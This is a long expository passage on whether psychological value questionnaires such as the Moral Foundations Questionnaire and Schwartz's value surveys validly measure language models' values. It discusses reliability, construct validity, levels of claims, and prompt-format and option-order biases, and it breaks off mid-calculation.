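# Do psychometric questionnaires measure the values of AI language models? Validity, refusals and the reading of moral profiles

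## How value questionnaires work in people and how they came to be given to language models

Social and personality psychologists commonly use questionnaires to study people's values. A person reads a series of short questions or statements, called items, and answers each one by choosing a number on a fixed scale. A researcher then combines the numbers into a few scores that represent how much the person cares about, for example, fairness or tradition. Since 2022, researchers have also given these items to large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text to produce more of it and which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. They publish the scores as the model's moral profile, often as a radar chart with one spoke per score. Such a profile is easy to produce, but knowing what it measures, if anything, is much harder and requires some understanding of how the questionnaires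 work in people, for whom psychologists wrote them.

### From answers to scores

Researchers have given the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to people in hundreds of studies and to language models in several. It is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share the same few kinds of moral intuition but differ, by culture and politics, in how much weight they give each. The original theory has five: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity.

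The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) has two parts. In the first, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone was cruel" are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second, they rate statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each part has three items for each of the five foundations, which gives thirty scored items, six per foundation. Each part also has one unscored catch item. The first concerns whether someone was good at maths, and respondents who rate that as highly relevant to right and wrong are probably not reading the items.

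Each score is the sum of the answers to the relevant items. If a respondent answers the six care items with 4, 5, 5, 3, 4 and 2, the care score is 23 on a scale from 0 to 30. Many researchers then divide by six to return to the scale of the answers, which gives 3.83 out of 5 here. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, the plan for a study of online donations, uses averages of this kind, so anyone comparing profiles from different papers needs to know whether each paper reports sums or averages. A score also means little without other people's scores to compare it with. Graham, Haidt and Nosek give the averages of politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity, so a care score of 23 is slightly high for that group.

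Every MFQ item has the same weight, so moving one answer by one step changes the average for its foundation by a sixth of a point. No items are reverse-scored, so a higher answer always raises the score, and a respondent who agreed with everything would appear deeply committed to all five foundations.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced the successor, MFQ-2, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution). A person can care about both, or neither. They also dropped the relevance format, which had lowered the agreement between items and confused some researchers, and kept only statements, which respondents rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely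 well"). They cut 116 candidate items in stages to 36, six for each of six scales.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values covers more than morality. Its best-known form has ten values: universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. His Portrait Values Questionnaire asks about them indirectly. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. The score for a value is the average over its items. The direction of the scale differs between versions, which makes scoring mistakes easy. *Who is GPT-3?* (Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg, 2022) gave a language model the 21-item version from the European Social Survey, where 1 means "very much like me" and researchers must reverse each answer (7 minus the answer)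 before averaging. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) used the 57-item revision, where 1 means "not like me at all" and answers don't need reversing. The 21-item version has only about two items per value, so a single odd answer can change a score considerably.

### What makes a score a measurement

Nobody can observe concern for fairness directly. It is a construct, a property that researchers postulate and that the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Any score meant to measure a construct raises two separate questions.

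Reliability is how far scores stay the same when only irrelevant conditions change. The day of the test is one such condition. The particular choice of items is another, since six different questions about care ought to give roughly the same answer about a person. Researchers usually check the second with Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items,

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

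If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is about 0. By convention researchers want at least .70, and the MFQ sometimes falls short. The donation protocol lists alphas from .65 for fairness to .84 for purity, and Atari and colleagues found a similar range among 840 people in India and the United States. For six items, an alpha of .65 implies an average correlation between items of only about .24. For the newer instrument, PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports better results, with values between .73 and .95 across 19 nations on a related coefficient, omega. Both coefficients depend on differences between respondents, so they describe the answers of a particular population and are not fixed properties of the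 questionnaire.

A questionnaire can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Six items that all measured a respondent's wish to look good would correlate strongly with one another. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of it.

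Suppose, as Cronbach and Meehl do, that a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. Someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because academic ambition could produce the same correlation. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states have the highest average score and psychopathic personalities the lowest. The test has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, though a test of ambition should correlate with both. These findings support the anxiety interpretation because theory predicts which relations appear and which do not. In *The Nomological Network*, Trochim explains that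 "nomological", the name for such a web of predictions, comes from the Greek for "lawful".

Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two measures of the same construct fail to correlate as expected, the result alone does not show whether the fault lies in the first measure, the second or the construct itself. This warning is quite relevant to language models. They also distrust any single criterion, which is an independent measure used to check a test. For example, a scale of attitudes toward the church should separate churchgoers from others, but a perfect separation would be suspicious because people attend church for many reasons.

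Psychologists have not always met this standard. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Human validation is a useful standard for studies of models, but it is incomplete, so these studies cannot assume that a questionnaire is valid even in people.

### The evidence in people

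The usual checklist for validity today is the 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It distinguishes five kinds of validity evidence: content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences. The value questionnaires have some evidence of each kind, but much more of some kinds than of others.

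Evidence from content concerns whether the items cover the construct. Critics fairly complained that the first MFQ neglected equality, and Atari and colleagues responded in the MFQ-2 by defining the six foundations before writing items. Evidence from response processes concerns whether respondents understand each item and consult the attitude it is about when they answer. There is little such evidence for the MFQ. Catch items identify people who are not reading, and Atari and colleagues invited participants to flag unclear wording, but neither step shows how an attentive person chooses a rating.

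Internal structure is whether the items group as the theory requires, and the MFQ has had the most trouble here. A five-factor model fits people's answers better than a model with one or two factors, but Atari and colleagues concede that its fit has repeatedly fallen well below the usual thresholds. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) tested 11,496 participants across five studies and got a good fit only after dividing loyalty into clan and country and separating purity from sanctity, which made seven foundations. They also needed a general factor that partly reflects acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) used data from 464,229 respondents and found that the fit improved greatly once their model allowed for the difference between relevance items and agreement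 items. MFQ scores therefore partly reflect the format of the questions. Schwartz's theory has a better record. Pellert and colleagues call it the best-validated model of human values and note that the ten values emerge regularly in samples from around the world.

The MFQ's strength is how its scores relate to other variables. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* found across four studies that liberals endorsed care and fairness above the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more evenly. Atari and colleagues review many other links. Care scores correlate positively with empathy, fairness scores with concern for social justice, authority scores with respect for tradition, and purity scores with religious attendance and sensitivity to disgust. MFQ scores also predict people's positions on disputed political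 issues, even after researchers control for ideology, age, gender and religious attendance.

Most of these findings relate one self-report to another. That review's studies linking MFQ scores to voting and charitable giving are more useful to anyone who wants to know what a respondent will do. They give some evidence that the scores predict behaviour, mainly in Western populations. After work in Iran, Atari and two colleagues doubted that the scores were reliable or predicted social behaviour in less Western societies.

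The last kind, consequences, covers the benefits and harms of using the scores. Ranking nations by moral concern would be one such use, and the Iranian work shows why it is risky. Iranians and Americans answer the items in different patterns, so researchers cannot compare their raw scores directly (the scores lack what psychologists call measurement invariance). Psychologists therefore validate a questionnaire again for each new population. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) plan to recruit about 1,200 people to test whether a German translation of an existing questionnaire works.

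### The first studies of models

Computer scientists gave psychological tests to machines long before language models existed, but those were mostly intelligence tests, which have correct answers. Questions about values don't, so a researcher who scores them has to assume that the answers reflect something about the respondent. The early studies justified this assumption in different ways.

Miotto and colleagues asked what kind of person GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, would be if it were a participant. Social scientists might soon use such models as rough stand-ins for people in early research, and would need to know what kind of stand-in they had. The researchers presented each of the 21 Schwartz items separately, up to 100 times at each of eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. On average GPT-3 scored higher than people on all ten values, including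 conflicting ones such as conformity and self-direction, so the profile was hardly coherent. When the researchers instead included the earlier items and answers in each prompt, the profile changed greatly. Conformity fell from 4.51 to 2.17 and power from 5.34 to 2.92, while universalism stayed above 5. The values now clustered roughly as Schwartz's theory requires, although the correlations between them still bore little resemblance to those in people. Miotto and colleagues considered this second profile more human-like, but the model may equally have been continuing the pattern of answers in the prompt. They also warned that GPT-3's training text may have included the questionnaires and the research literature about them.

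Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ to several versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They put every item to each model 50 times, restarting from the instructions each time and varying the rating in the example answer so that it would not steer the result. They took the most frequent answer to each item as the model's answer and used the usual key to compute five scores. This method discards the spread of answers. With six options, an answer can win with as few as 10 of the 50 runs, and it is then recorded in the same way as a unanimous one.

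To compare a model with a human group, the researchers added up the absolute differences on the five foundations. One version of GPT-3, DaVinci2, was 1.23 from a sample of conservative internet users, 1.48 from moderates and 4.03 from liberals, so they called its default answers closest to those of conservatives. The distance from liberals is substantial, but the distances from conservatives and moderates differ by 0.25, which is about a step and a half on a single questionnaire item.

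They gave three reasons for using the MFQ: psychologists had validated it extensively in people, it separates political groups, and models trained on internet text may have absorbed the leanings of that text. They also assumed that a model's answers without any political prompt reflect the answers it would give in any application. Their argument depends mostly on that assumption, and they knew it was open to doubt, since GPT-3 might have trained on completed questionnaires. So they added a donation task to see whether prompts that shifted the scores also shifted behaviour. They also noticed that models with later safety training answered so confidently that the spread of their answers no longer resembled that of people.

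Pellert and colleagues gave the fullest argument for transferring these questionnaires from people to language models. Training text contains what they call sediments of the personalities, values and beliefs of the people who wrote it. A model that learns to reproduce the text will, "metaphorically speaking", take on some of these traits, which may then influence how it performs tasks such as screening job candidates. Since both the questionnaires and the models work in language, the questionnaires should be able to reveal these traits.

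The researchers avoided chatbots, whose answers vary from run to run, and used smaller open models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models assign a probability to every possible answer to an item, and the researchers convert the probabilities into scale scores. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), most of the models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than moderate Americans do. On the Schwartz questionnaire, most of them scored low on most values, whereas GPT-3 had scored high on everything when it was not shown its earlier answers. Both the models and the method differed, so it is unclear which produced the contrast.

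The sediment argument makes it plausible that models will give human-sounding answers. It gives less support to the claim that those answers are as consistent as one person's, because the text comes from millions of people who disagree, or that they have the same source as the model's behaviour. Pellert and colleagues accept that several of their assumptions remain untested and that the link to behaviour needs more research. Some later work, such as *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), defends using these instruments without assuming that models have psychological traits in the human sense. It argues that researchers can use them to describe regularities in a model's answers under stated prompts and to compare models.

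## Deciding what a model's score is supposed to show

Suppose a language model, model X, averages 4.5 out of 5 on the MFQ's care items and 2.8 on its authority items. A researcher who reports only those averages claims very little, but one who writes "model X values care over authority" may be claiming much more, and readers can't tell how much from the sentence. Each reading of it needs different evidence, so it is worth choosing one before writing any prompts.

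### From answers to claims

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane judges validity by whether the claims people base on a questionnaire's scores are plausible. Psychologists often call the questionnaire itself valid, but the same scores can support one claim and not another. For example, care scores may help to explain political differences among Americans and still be unsuitable for ranking Americans against Iranians.

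Kane's method, the argument-based approach, has two parts. The researcher writes out every inference between the raw answers and the final claim, and then looks for evidence for and against each one. Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, worked through five inferences for a 44-item questionnaire on health literacy. For model X, the five are roughly as follows:

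1. Scoring: from the model's replies to the averages of 4.5 and 2.8. This assumes that the researcher read every reply correctly, applied the right key and did not turn refusals into ratings without saying so.
2. Generalisation: from these answers to the answers that the model would give to other items about care and authority, in other wordings and on other days. This assumes that there is nothing special about the chosen items and prompt.
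3. Extrapolation: from answers in a test to conduct in real use, which is how *Validation of educational assessments* describes this step. This assumes that whatever shapes the ratings also shapes the conduct.
4. Theory-based interpretation: from the pattern of answers and conduct to concern for care and respect for authority, as moral foundations theory defines them. This assumes that the theory applies to language models.
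5. Implications: from that interpretation to a decision, such as choosing model X for a hospital's helpline. This assumes that concern for care is relevant to the work and that the scores give enough information to decide.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the approach to machine-learning benchmarks. They write the argument as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, implies the inference I. Following Kane, they compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because the conclusion can fail if any one of them fails, however sound the others are. For example, even a thousand perfectly scored runs don't support a claim about behaviour if nobody has observed the behaviour.

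When the evidence doesn't support a claim based on a model's score, the researcher can often make a smaller claim. For example, researchers collected a new set of images to match ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. Models performed about 11 to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking did not change. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores show reasonably well which model is better but are a poor guide to how many errors a model will make elsewhere.

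"Care over authority" is also a ranking, so a tendency to agree with everything roughly cancels out, because it raises both averages. But the ranking is less informative than it looks. The politically moderate Americans whom Graham, Haidt and Nosek describe also put care first, and a model that had merely picked up the typical human answer would do the same.

### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence about model X can make any of four claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

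| Claim about | What "model X values care over authority" means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | In these runs, model X rated the care items higher than the authority items. | Someone repeats the runs with the same version, prompts and settings, and the difference disappears. |
| Similar items | Model X would also put care first on other items about care and authority. | The order reverses when the wording, format or choice of items changes. |
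| Behaviour | When care and authority conflict in real use, model X usually acts on care. | In such conflicts, model X usually follows the authority. |
| Internal state | Something inside model X produces both the answers and the behaviour. | Changing that state alters the answers but not the behaviour, or the reverse. |

To support the claim about answers, researchers need only a complete record. Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, so Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to keep the version, date, settings, exact prompts and raw outputs. The claim involves no moral theory, so it would be just as true if the researcher called the care items "list A" and the authority items "list B".

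Supporting the claim about similar items requires varied items and wordings. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify generalising from a test: the test material is independent of the model, it is a random sample of the material of interest, and it is large enough. The MFQ does badly on all three. Its items have been public since 2008 and may be in the training text, psychologists selected them deliberately, and there are only six per foundation. This removes the usual statistical support for the claim but does not refute it, since weaker conditions sometimes suffice. Running the same six items another 50 times makes their average more precise but does not show how the model would answer other items.

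Some findings have already failed as evidence of models' moral priorities. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) describes a study in which GPT models appeared to prefer saving more lives and to put humans before animals. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. The original results still show how the models answered under the first labels, but they don't support a claim about the models' moral priorities.

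To test the claim about behaviour, the researcher needs situations in which care and authority conflict. For example, a manager might tell model X, working as a customer assistant, not to mention a fault that could injure someone. If model X usually warns the customer anyway, the claim is true of it, at least in this kind of case. But the questionnaire scores may still not predict behaviour, because a model with the opposite scores might give the same warning. To show that they do, the researcher has to compare several models, or several versions of one model, and find that those scoring higher on care relative to authority protect the customer more often.

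Even a strong correlation of that kind would not establish an internal state. A developer might have trained the model separately to give approved answers to moral questions and to warn people about danger, so the answers and the behaviour would agree without a common source inside the model. Evidence for a common source has to come from interventions. Researchers can disable part of the network (ablation), copy internal values from one run into another (activation patching) or edit the model directly. Under Lin's workflow, researchers need such evidence to claim that a model's processes resemble human cognition, and it is equally appropriate here even if nobody thinks the state is human-like. If the claim is right, weakening the state should lower both the care ratings and the number of warnings without affecting unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. A negative result is harder to interpret,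 since the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the network.

Some theorists would not speak of measurement without this last kind of support. On the causal account of validity, described in Lin's review, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider this account compatible with Kane's, because it concerns what measurement is, while Kane's concerns how to justify a conclusion. So a researcher can have good evidence about model X's answers, or even its behaviour, without measuring its values in the causal sense.

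All four claims concern one model. If the researcher adds "more than model Y does" or "more than most people do", the scores may also need measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of concern for care have the same chance of choosing each rating, whichever group they belong to. Lin's workflow does not require this for studies of a single model, but requires it before anyone directly compares models' scores with people's.

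### What "values" could refer to

Researchers also disagree about what a model's answers are evidence of. They could reflect a disposition of the model, a character it plays or a summary of its training text.

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, and it does not require feelings. How much more "values" requires depends on the definition. Lin's review gives the example of a model that endorses "I worry about the future". In people, anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a self that persists and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have these. Model X could still value care if that means tending to choose the caring option, but the claim is much harder to support if it means minding what happens to people.

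On the character view, a language model writes what a particular speaker would plausibly say, so the moral profile describes that speaker. The speaker is a helpful assistant by default, but a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a described person) can replace it. This would explain why GPT-3's profile changed so much when Miotto and colleagues included its earlier answers in each prompt, since those answers suggested what kind of person was speaking.

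The summary view goes back to Pellert and colleagues, who expect human writers to leave traces in a model. On this view, the model's answers mostly reflect what people have written about care and authority, and they need not guide its behaviour. In a review, Lin warns of a related mistake, in which a model reproduces a stereotype from its training text and researchers report it as a stable value of the model.

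These views make different predictions. Suppose a researcher tells model X to answer as a stern army officer. If its ratings and behaviour both stay the same, that favours the disposition view. If both shift towards respect for authority, that favours the character view. If only the ratings shift, the model has probably drawn on what people write about officers without adopting an officer's priorities. The test is not decisive, partly because the views overlap. A model trained to play one character nearly all the time has a disposition to play that character.

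The claims about answers and similar items do not depend on this disagreement. The claim about behaviour can be true on any of the three views, provided that the researcher specifies the prompts under which the model behaves this way. A hospital that always uses the default assistant can reasonably study that assistant, but a company whose customers write their own persona prompts cannot assume that the default profile will hold under those prompts.

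### Human tests or tests built for AI

Critics sometimes understate the case for using human questionnaires. Care, fairness and obedience matter to people, so people want to know about them in models, even if models differ more in other ways. Psychologists have already defined the constructs, written the items and derived predictions that researchers can test on models. Since models learn from human text, human moral concepts are also a sensible place to start looking for structure in their answers. And researchers have to try a questionnaire on a new kind of respondent to find out whether it still works.

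Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call on researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the arm has no pulse. They argue that treating a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait is an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing is being studied.

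Sühr and colleagues base their argument on two mismatches. First, psychologists select test items and check how they relate to traits in a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, which doesn't include language models. Second, the constructs may not fit models, because they summarise regularities in the lives of people with bodies and social ties, and the regularities in models may be quite different. The paper illustrates the population mismatch with a personality-test item about being inventive. The trait of open-mindedness accounts for about 36% of the variance in ratings of this item among 470 people, but about 6% over 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4.

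They also object that many studies could hardly have failed. Average human scores on the same test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, close to the midpoint. The test has reverse-scored items, so a model that gives every item the same rating can also end up near the midpoint. If the model's profile resembles the human average, researchers call it human-like, and if it doesn't, they can say the model has a different personality.

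Human constructs are familiar, which counts in favour of the questionnaires but is also a risk. A reader who learns that model X is high in care will tend to assume it also has everything that goes with care in people, such as empathy. Sühr and colleagues therefore want any claim about a trait with a human counterpart to fit the wider pattern of relations that psychologists have found for that trait in people. This requirement seems right, and it means more work for a researcher who keeps the human name for a score.

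The robot arm is a less convincing comparison. It fits the claim about an internal state, but models do make observable choices between protecting someone and following an order, and a questionnaire score might predict those choices. Their GPT-4 example also depended on giving a human test to a model. They could fairly reply that checking whether a test transfers is different from publishing its scores as traits. But then their argument supports only a rule against interpreting the scores as human traits until the checks succeed, not a ban on giving models human questionnaires.

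Tests built for AI would need the same validation. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as the population of language models or what a representative sample would look like, and that models may change too quickly for anyone to settle either question. New constructs also take time to establish. In their example, cognitive scientists began to separate working memory from short-term memory in 1974 and needed decades of experiments to show that the two are distinct.

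Lin's review proposes a compromise, the computational analog, which keeps a construct's role in the theory but allows for the differences between people and models. In Lin's workflow, researchers remove wording that only makes sense for humans and tie the items to outputs they can observe. For example, they might replace a rating of a statement about chastity or respect for one's father with a choice between two replies to a user whose employer has told model X to hide a danger. Existing human averages don't apply to the new items, so a researcher who wants to compare models with people has to give those items to people too. For a study of how a model will behave in use, the benefits probably outweigh this drawback.

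### One respondent or a population

The GPT-4 result depends on treating 100 runs of one model as 100 people, a choice that Sühr and colleagues themselves call disputable. In people, the link between an item and a trait comes from stable differences between individuals. Runs of one model with the same instructions differ because the software picks its words partly at random, and the researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's rating never varied. A weak link across such runs may show only that random variation has no personality structure, which is unsurprising. Sühr and colleagues add that earlier work that created variation in other ways, including persona prompts, did not find measurement invariance either.

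A researcher can instead treat model X as one respondent. The runs are then repeated measurements, as if one person had answered the same questions many times without remembering earlier attempts. Their average and spread show how model X answers and how consistently. The researcher cannot use them to calculate an ordinary reliability coefficient or run a factor analysis (a search for groups of items that vary together), because both need differences between respondents. If every run gives identical answers, the variance of the total score is zero and Cronbach's alpha is undefined.

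Adding other models gives the researcher more respondents, but not necessarily independent ones. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from a small number of originals. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers look for common abilities behind many models' scores on ability tests, they often extract little more than the size of the models. Value scores need not follow size, but shared safety training could have a similar effect. Answers to the items would then vary together across models because of how developers trained the models, and a researcher might mistake this for a moral foundation.

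Persona prompts are an easier way to get a population of respondents. A researcher might tell model X to answer as each of 200 described people and treat the results as 200 respondents. This creates enough variation for alpha and factor analysis, and allows a comparison with the spread of answers in a real human sample. The design is sensible for testing how well model X imitates differences between people, but poor for finding out what model X itself values, because the variation comes from the personas the researcher wrote. If the 200 included more soldiers and fewer nurses, the average authority score would probably rise even though the model had not changed.

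For claims about language models in general, one model given 200 personas is still a sample of one. Lin's workflow includes a warning against treating dependent observations as independent, which makes results look more certain than they are. The average across personas can support a claim about how model X behaves in use only if the personas represent the prompts its users write and the researcher has checked the ratings against the model's behaviour under those prompts.

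## Administering the items and checking that the answers are stable

People usually fill in the MFQ on a standard form. There is no such form for language models, so the researcher has to decide how to present the items to model X, how to read its replies and how often to ask. Some of these decisions change the scores considerably.

### Choosing the format

Researchers can put each item in its own conversation or give the model the whole questionnaire at once. In separate conversations, model X's earlier ratings aren't in the prompt, so if its six care ratings agree, copying the first one can't be the reason. Giving the whole questionnaire at once is closer to how people take it, but each answer then becomes part of the prompt for the next, which was enough to change GPT-3's profile in Miotto and colleagues' study. Separate conversations are therefore the safer default. Researchers who use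 the whole questionnaire should at least shuffle the items between runs, so that no item always follows the same one.

Keeping the original wording allows comparison with published human averages, but the items are public, so models may have seen them in training. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of cultural values for language models, cites evidence that some models' training text included the Portrait Values Questionnaire. New wording makes recall less likely, but the human averages no longer apply, and the answers may be no more stable. In one case the paper describes, the noise in a survey item fell from 1.45 to 0.95 times the spread between models when researchers returned to the original wording. A reasonable compromise is to use the original items for the main scores and a few careful paraphrases of each as a check.

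Most studies ask for a number or a letter because it is easy to score. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, looked at 53 studies that used language models to simulate people and found that only 11 included any free text and only four relied mainly on it. They argue for using more free text because it can reveal a model's reasons, as well as opinions the researcher did not list. The argument also applies to moral profiles, because a forced rating can create a preference the model would not otherwise express. Didenko and colleagues mention a check on an older test with two options per question, in which five of six free-text replies from GPT-4 favoured neither option.

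Someone has to turn free-text answers into scores, which adds another source of error. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports that in early trials, models rarely gave a usable answer unless the prompt told them to pick an option. Ratings are the practical choice for the scores, and free-text answers to a few items help to show whether the ratings mean what they seem to mean.

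The number of response options also affects the answers. Rupprecht and colleagues found that most models' answers became less stable as the scale got longer, and that all nine models moved towards the centre when a four-point scale gained a middle option. The original MFQ has six options and no middle, while the MFQ-2 has five, including a middle one, so a model could look more moderate on the newer version for this reason alone.

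A researcher can get a model's answer by reading what it writes or by looking up the probability it assigns to each option as its next token (a word or part of a word). Probabilities give the whole spread of answers from a single run. But commercial providers reveal few or none of them, and Rupprecht and colleagues point out that the most likely first token can misrepresent the answer the model goes on to write. Researchers also rescale the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1, which hides the chance of any other reply, such as a refusal. Written answers are better evidence for claims about behaviour because users see text. Probabilities are most useful with open models, where they make small effects easier to detect.

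At temperature 0, a model nearly always picks its most likely token. This makes results easier to reproduce but hides uncertainty. A model that would otherwise choose 4 in 51% of runs and 3 in the rest gives 4 almost every time. The output can still vary at this setting. Didenko and colleagues describe a test in which 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts. In their own study, they found no significant difference in scores between temperature 0 and the providers' recommended settings across 11 models. Temperature may therefore matter little for averages, and a researcher interested in ordinary use can choose the provider's recommended setting. Didenko and colleagues also let five models reason before answering, which changed 3% to 10% of the choices.

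### Option order and labels

A model can favour an option because of its position in the list or the letter or number attached to it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, show how this habit can look like a moral preference. They re-examined the study mentioned earlier, in which models chose which group of people or animals a self-driving car should spare and seemed to prefer saving more lives. The study's software had put the option that spared more lives in Case 1 about three times as often as in Case 2, so a model that tended to choose Case 1 would seem to care about saving lives. It would also seem to prefer pets to people, because the software had usually put the option that spared pets in Case 1 too.

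Oh and Demberg then generated new scenarios with balanced positions. One version of a small model, OLMo, chose Case 2 in 99% of them and showed almost no preference on many of the moral dimensions. The larger Llama 3.1 70B had clearer preferences, but 19% of its answers changed when they swapped the two scenarios, and 20% when they relabelled the cases "(A)" and "(B)". They ran the models at temperature 0.6, so some answers would have changed even with identical prompts. About 11% changed when they altered only the separator between parts of the prompt, which suggests that order and labels have an effect beyond this random variation.

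The best-known test of the problem, from 2024, used census questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey and recorded the probability of each answer. They then shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. A model that attends only to content should choose A equally often whatever the question, so for *k* options they defined

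A-bias = P(the model chooses A) − 1/*k*.

They found substantial A-bias in every model. It was strongest in the smaller ones, and training models to follow instructions did not remove it.

To correct for the effect of answer order, they averaged each answer's probability over the different orders. Their example is a question about whether a person has given birth in the past year. With "Yes" as A and "No" as B, the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to A and 0.11 to B, which rescales to 88% for "Yes". With the answers swapped, it assigns 0.80 to A and 0.15 to B, which rescales to 16% for "Yes". The average for "Yes" is 52%. A researcher who had used only the first order would have concluded that the model strongly favors "Yes", when in fact it favors whichever answer is labeled A.

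After this correction, models without instruction training gave almost uniform answers to every question. The instruction-trained models varied more, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only six of the 25 questions. This is hardly surprising for census questions, since a model has no sex or household, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern with surveys of opinions and values. These models are now several generations old, so the effect sizes are mainly of historical interest, but the result still shows that correcting for order can leave very little of an apparent preference.

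Neutral labels do not stop a model's answers from depending on the label or position of an option. Small models favoured I when it replaced B, perhaps because both A and I often begin English sentences. Letters such as R and S somewhat reduced the label effect, but the position of the options then mattered more.

Rupprecht and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on questions closer to a moral questionnaire. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people about family, trust and whether various acts are justifiable, among other topics. Nine models answered the original and eleven altered versions of each question, 25 times per version, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The alterations included reversing the answer options, removing the "don't know" option, adding or removing a middle option, urging the model not to refuse, introducing typing errors, substituting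 synonyms and paraphrasing the question.

Every model chose the original first option more often when it came last, with increases ranging from 5% to more than twentyfold. Reversing the options left the spread of answers exactly the same for 69% of the questions in the most stable model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and for none in the least stable, Llama 3.2 1B. Paraphrasing generally made answers less stable than substituting synonyms did, and eight of the nine models were least stable when a paraphrase was combined with reversed options. The paper does not make clear whether each answer kept its number when the order changed, so these results do not cleanly separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its label.

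Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for A, normally the first option, while Rupprecht and colleagues found a preference for the last option. The two studies used different models, labels and ways of reading the answer, so researchers cannot use either result to correct for bias in other models. They have to measure the bias in the model and format they are using. This is especially important with the MFQ, because its options run from lowest to highest and it has no reverse-scored items, so a preference for the last option would raise the scores on all five foundations.

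Asking a two-option question in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant bias toward the first option. Suppose model X would choose an answer with probability *p*, and coming first adds *b* while coming second subtracts it. The two orders give *p* + *b* and *p* − *b*, and the average is *p*. But if model X always picks the first option, the orders give 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5 whatever it would otherwise have preferred. Rating scales have the same problem. A model that always picks the last option rates an MFQ item 5 in the usual order and 0 in reverse, and the average of 2.5 looks like moderate concern. Researchers should therefore report the difference between the orders as well as the average, and treat items with a large difference as uninformative. Reversing the options also does not correct for acquiescence, since a model that tends to agree can find "agree" at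 either end.

### Why repeats do not replace items

Repeating an item takes little time or money, so researchers often ask the same few items many times. A short calculation shows that this adds little evidence about how a model would answer similar items.

Suppose model X answers six care items. Its average ratings differ from item to item with a variance of 1.0, and its answers to any one item differ from run to run with a variance of 0.25. If the six items stand for a larger set of possible care items, the standard error of the care score, which is its typical sampling error, is

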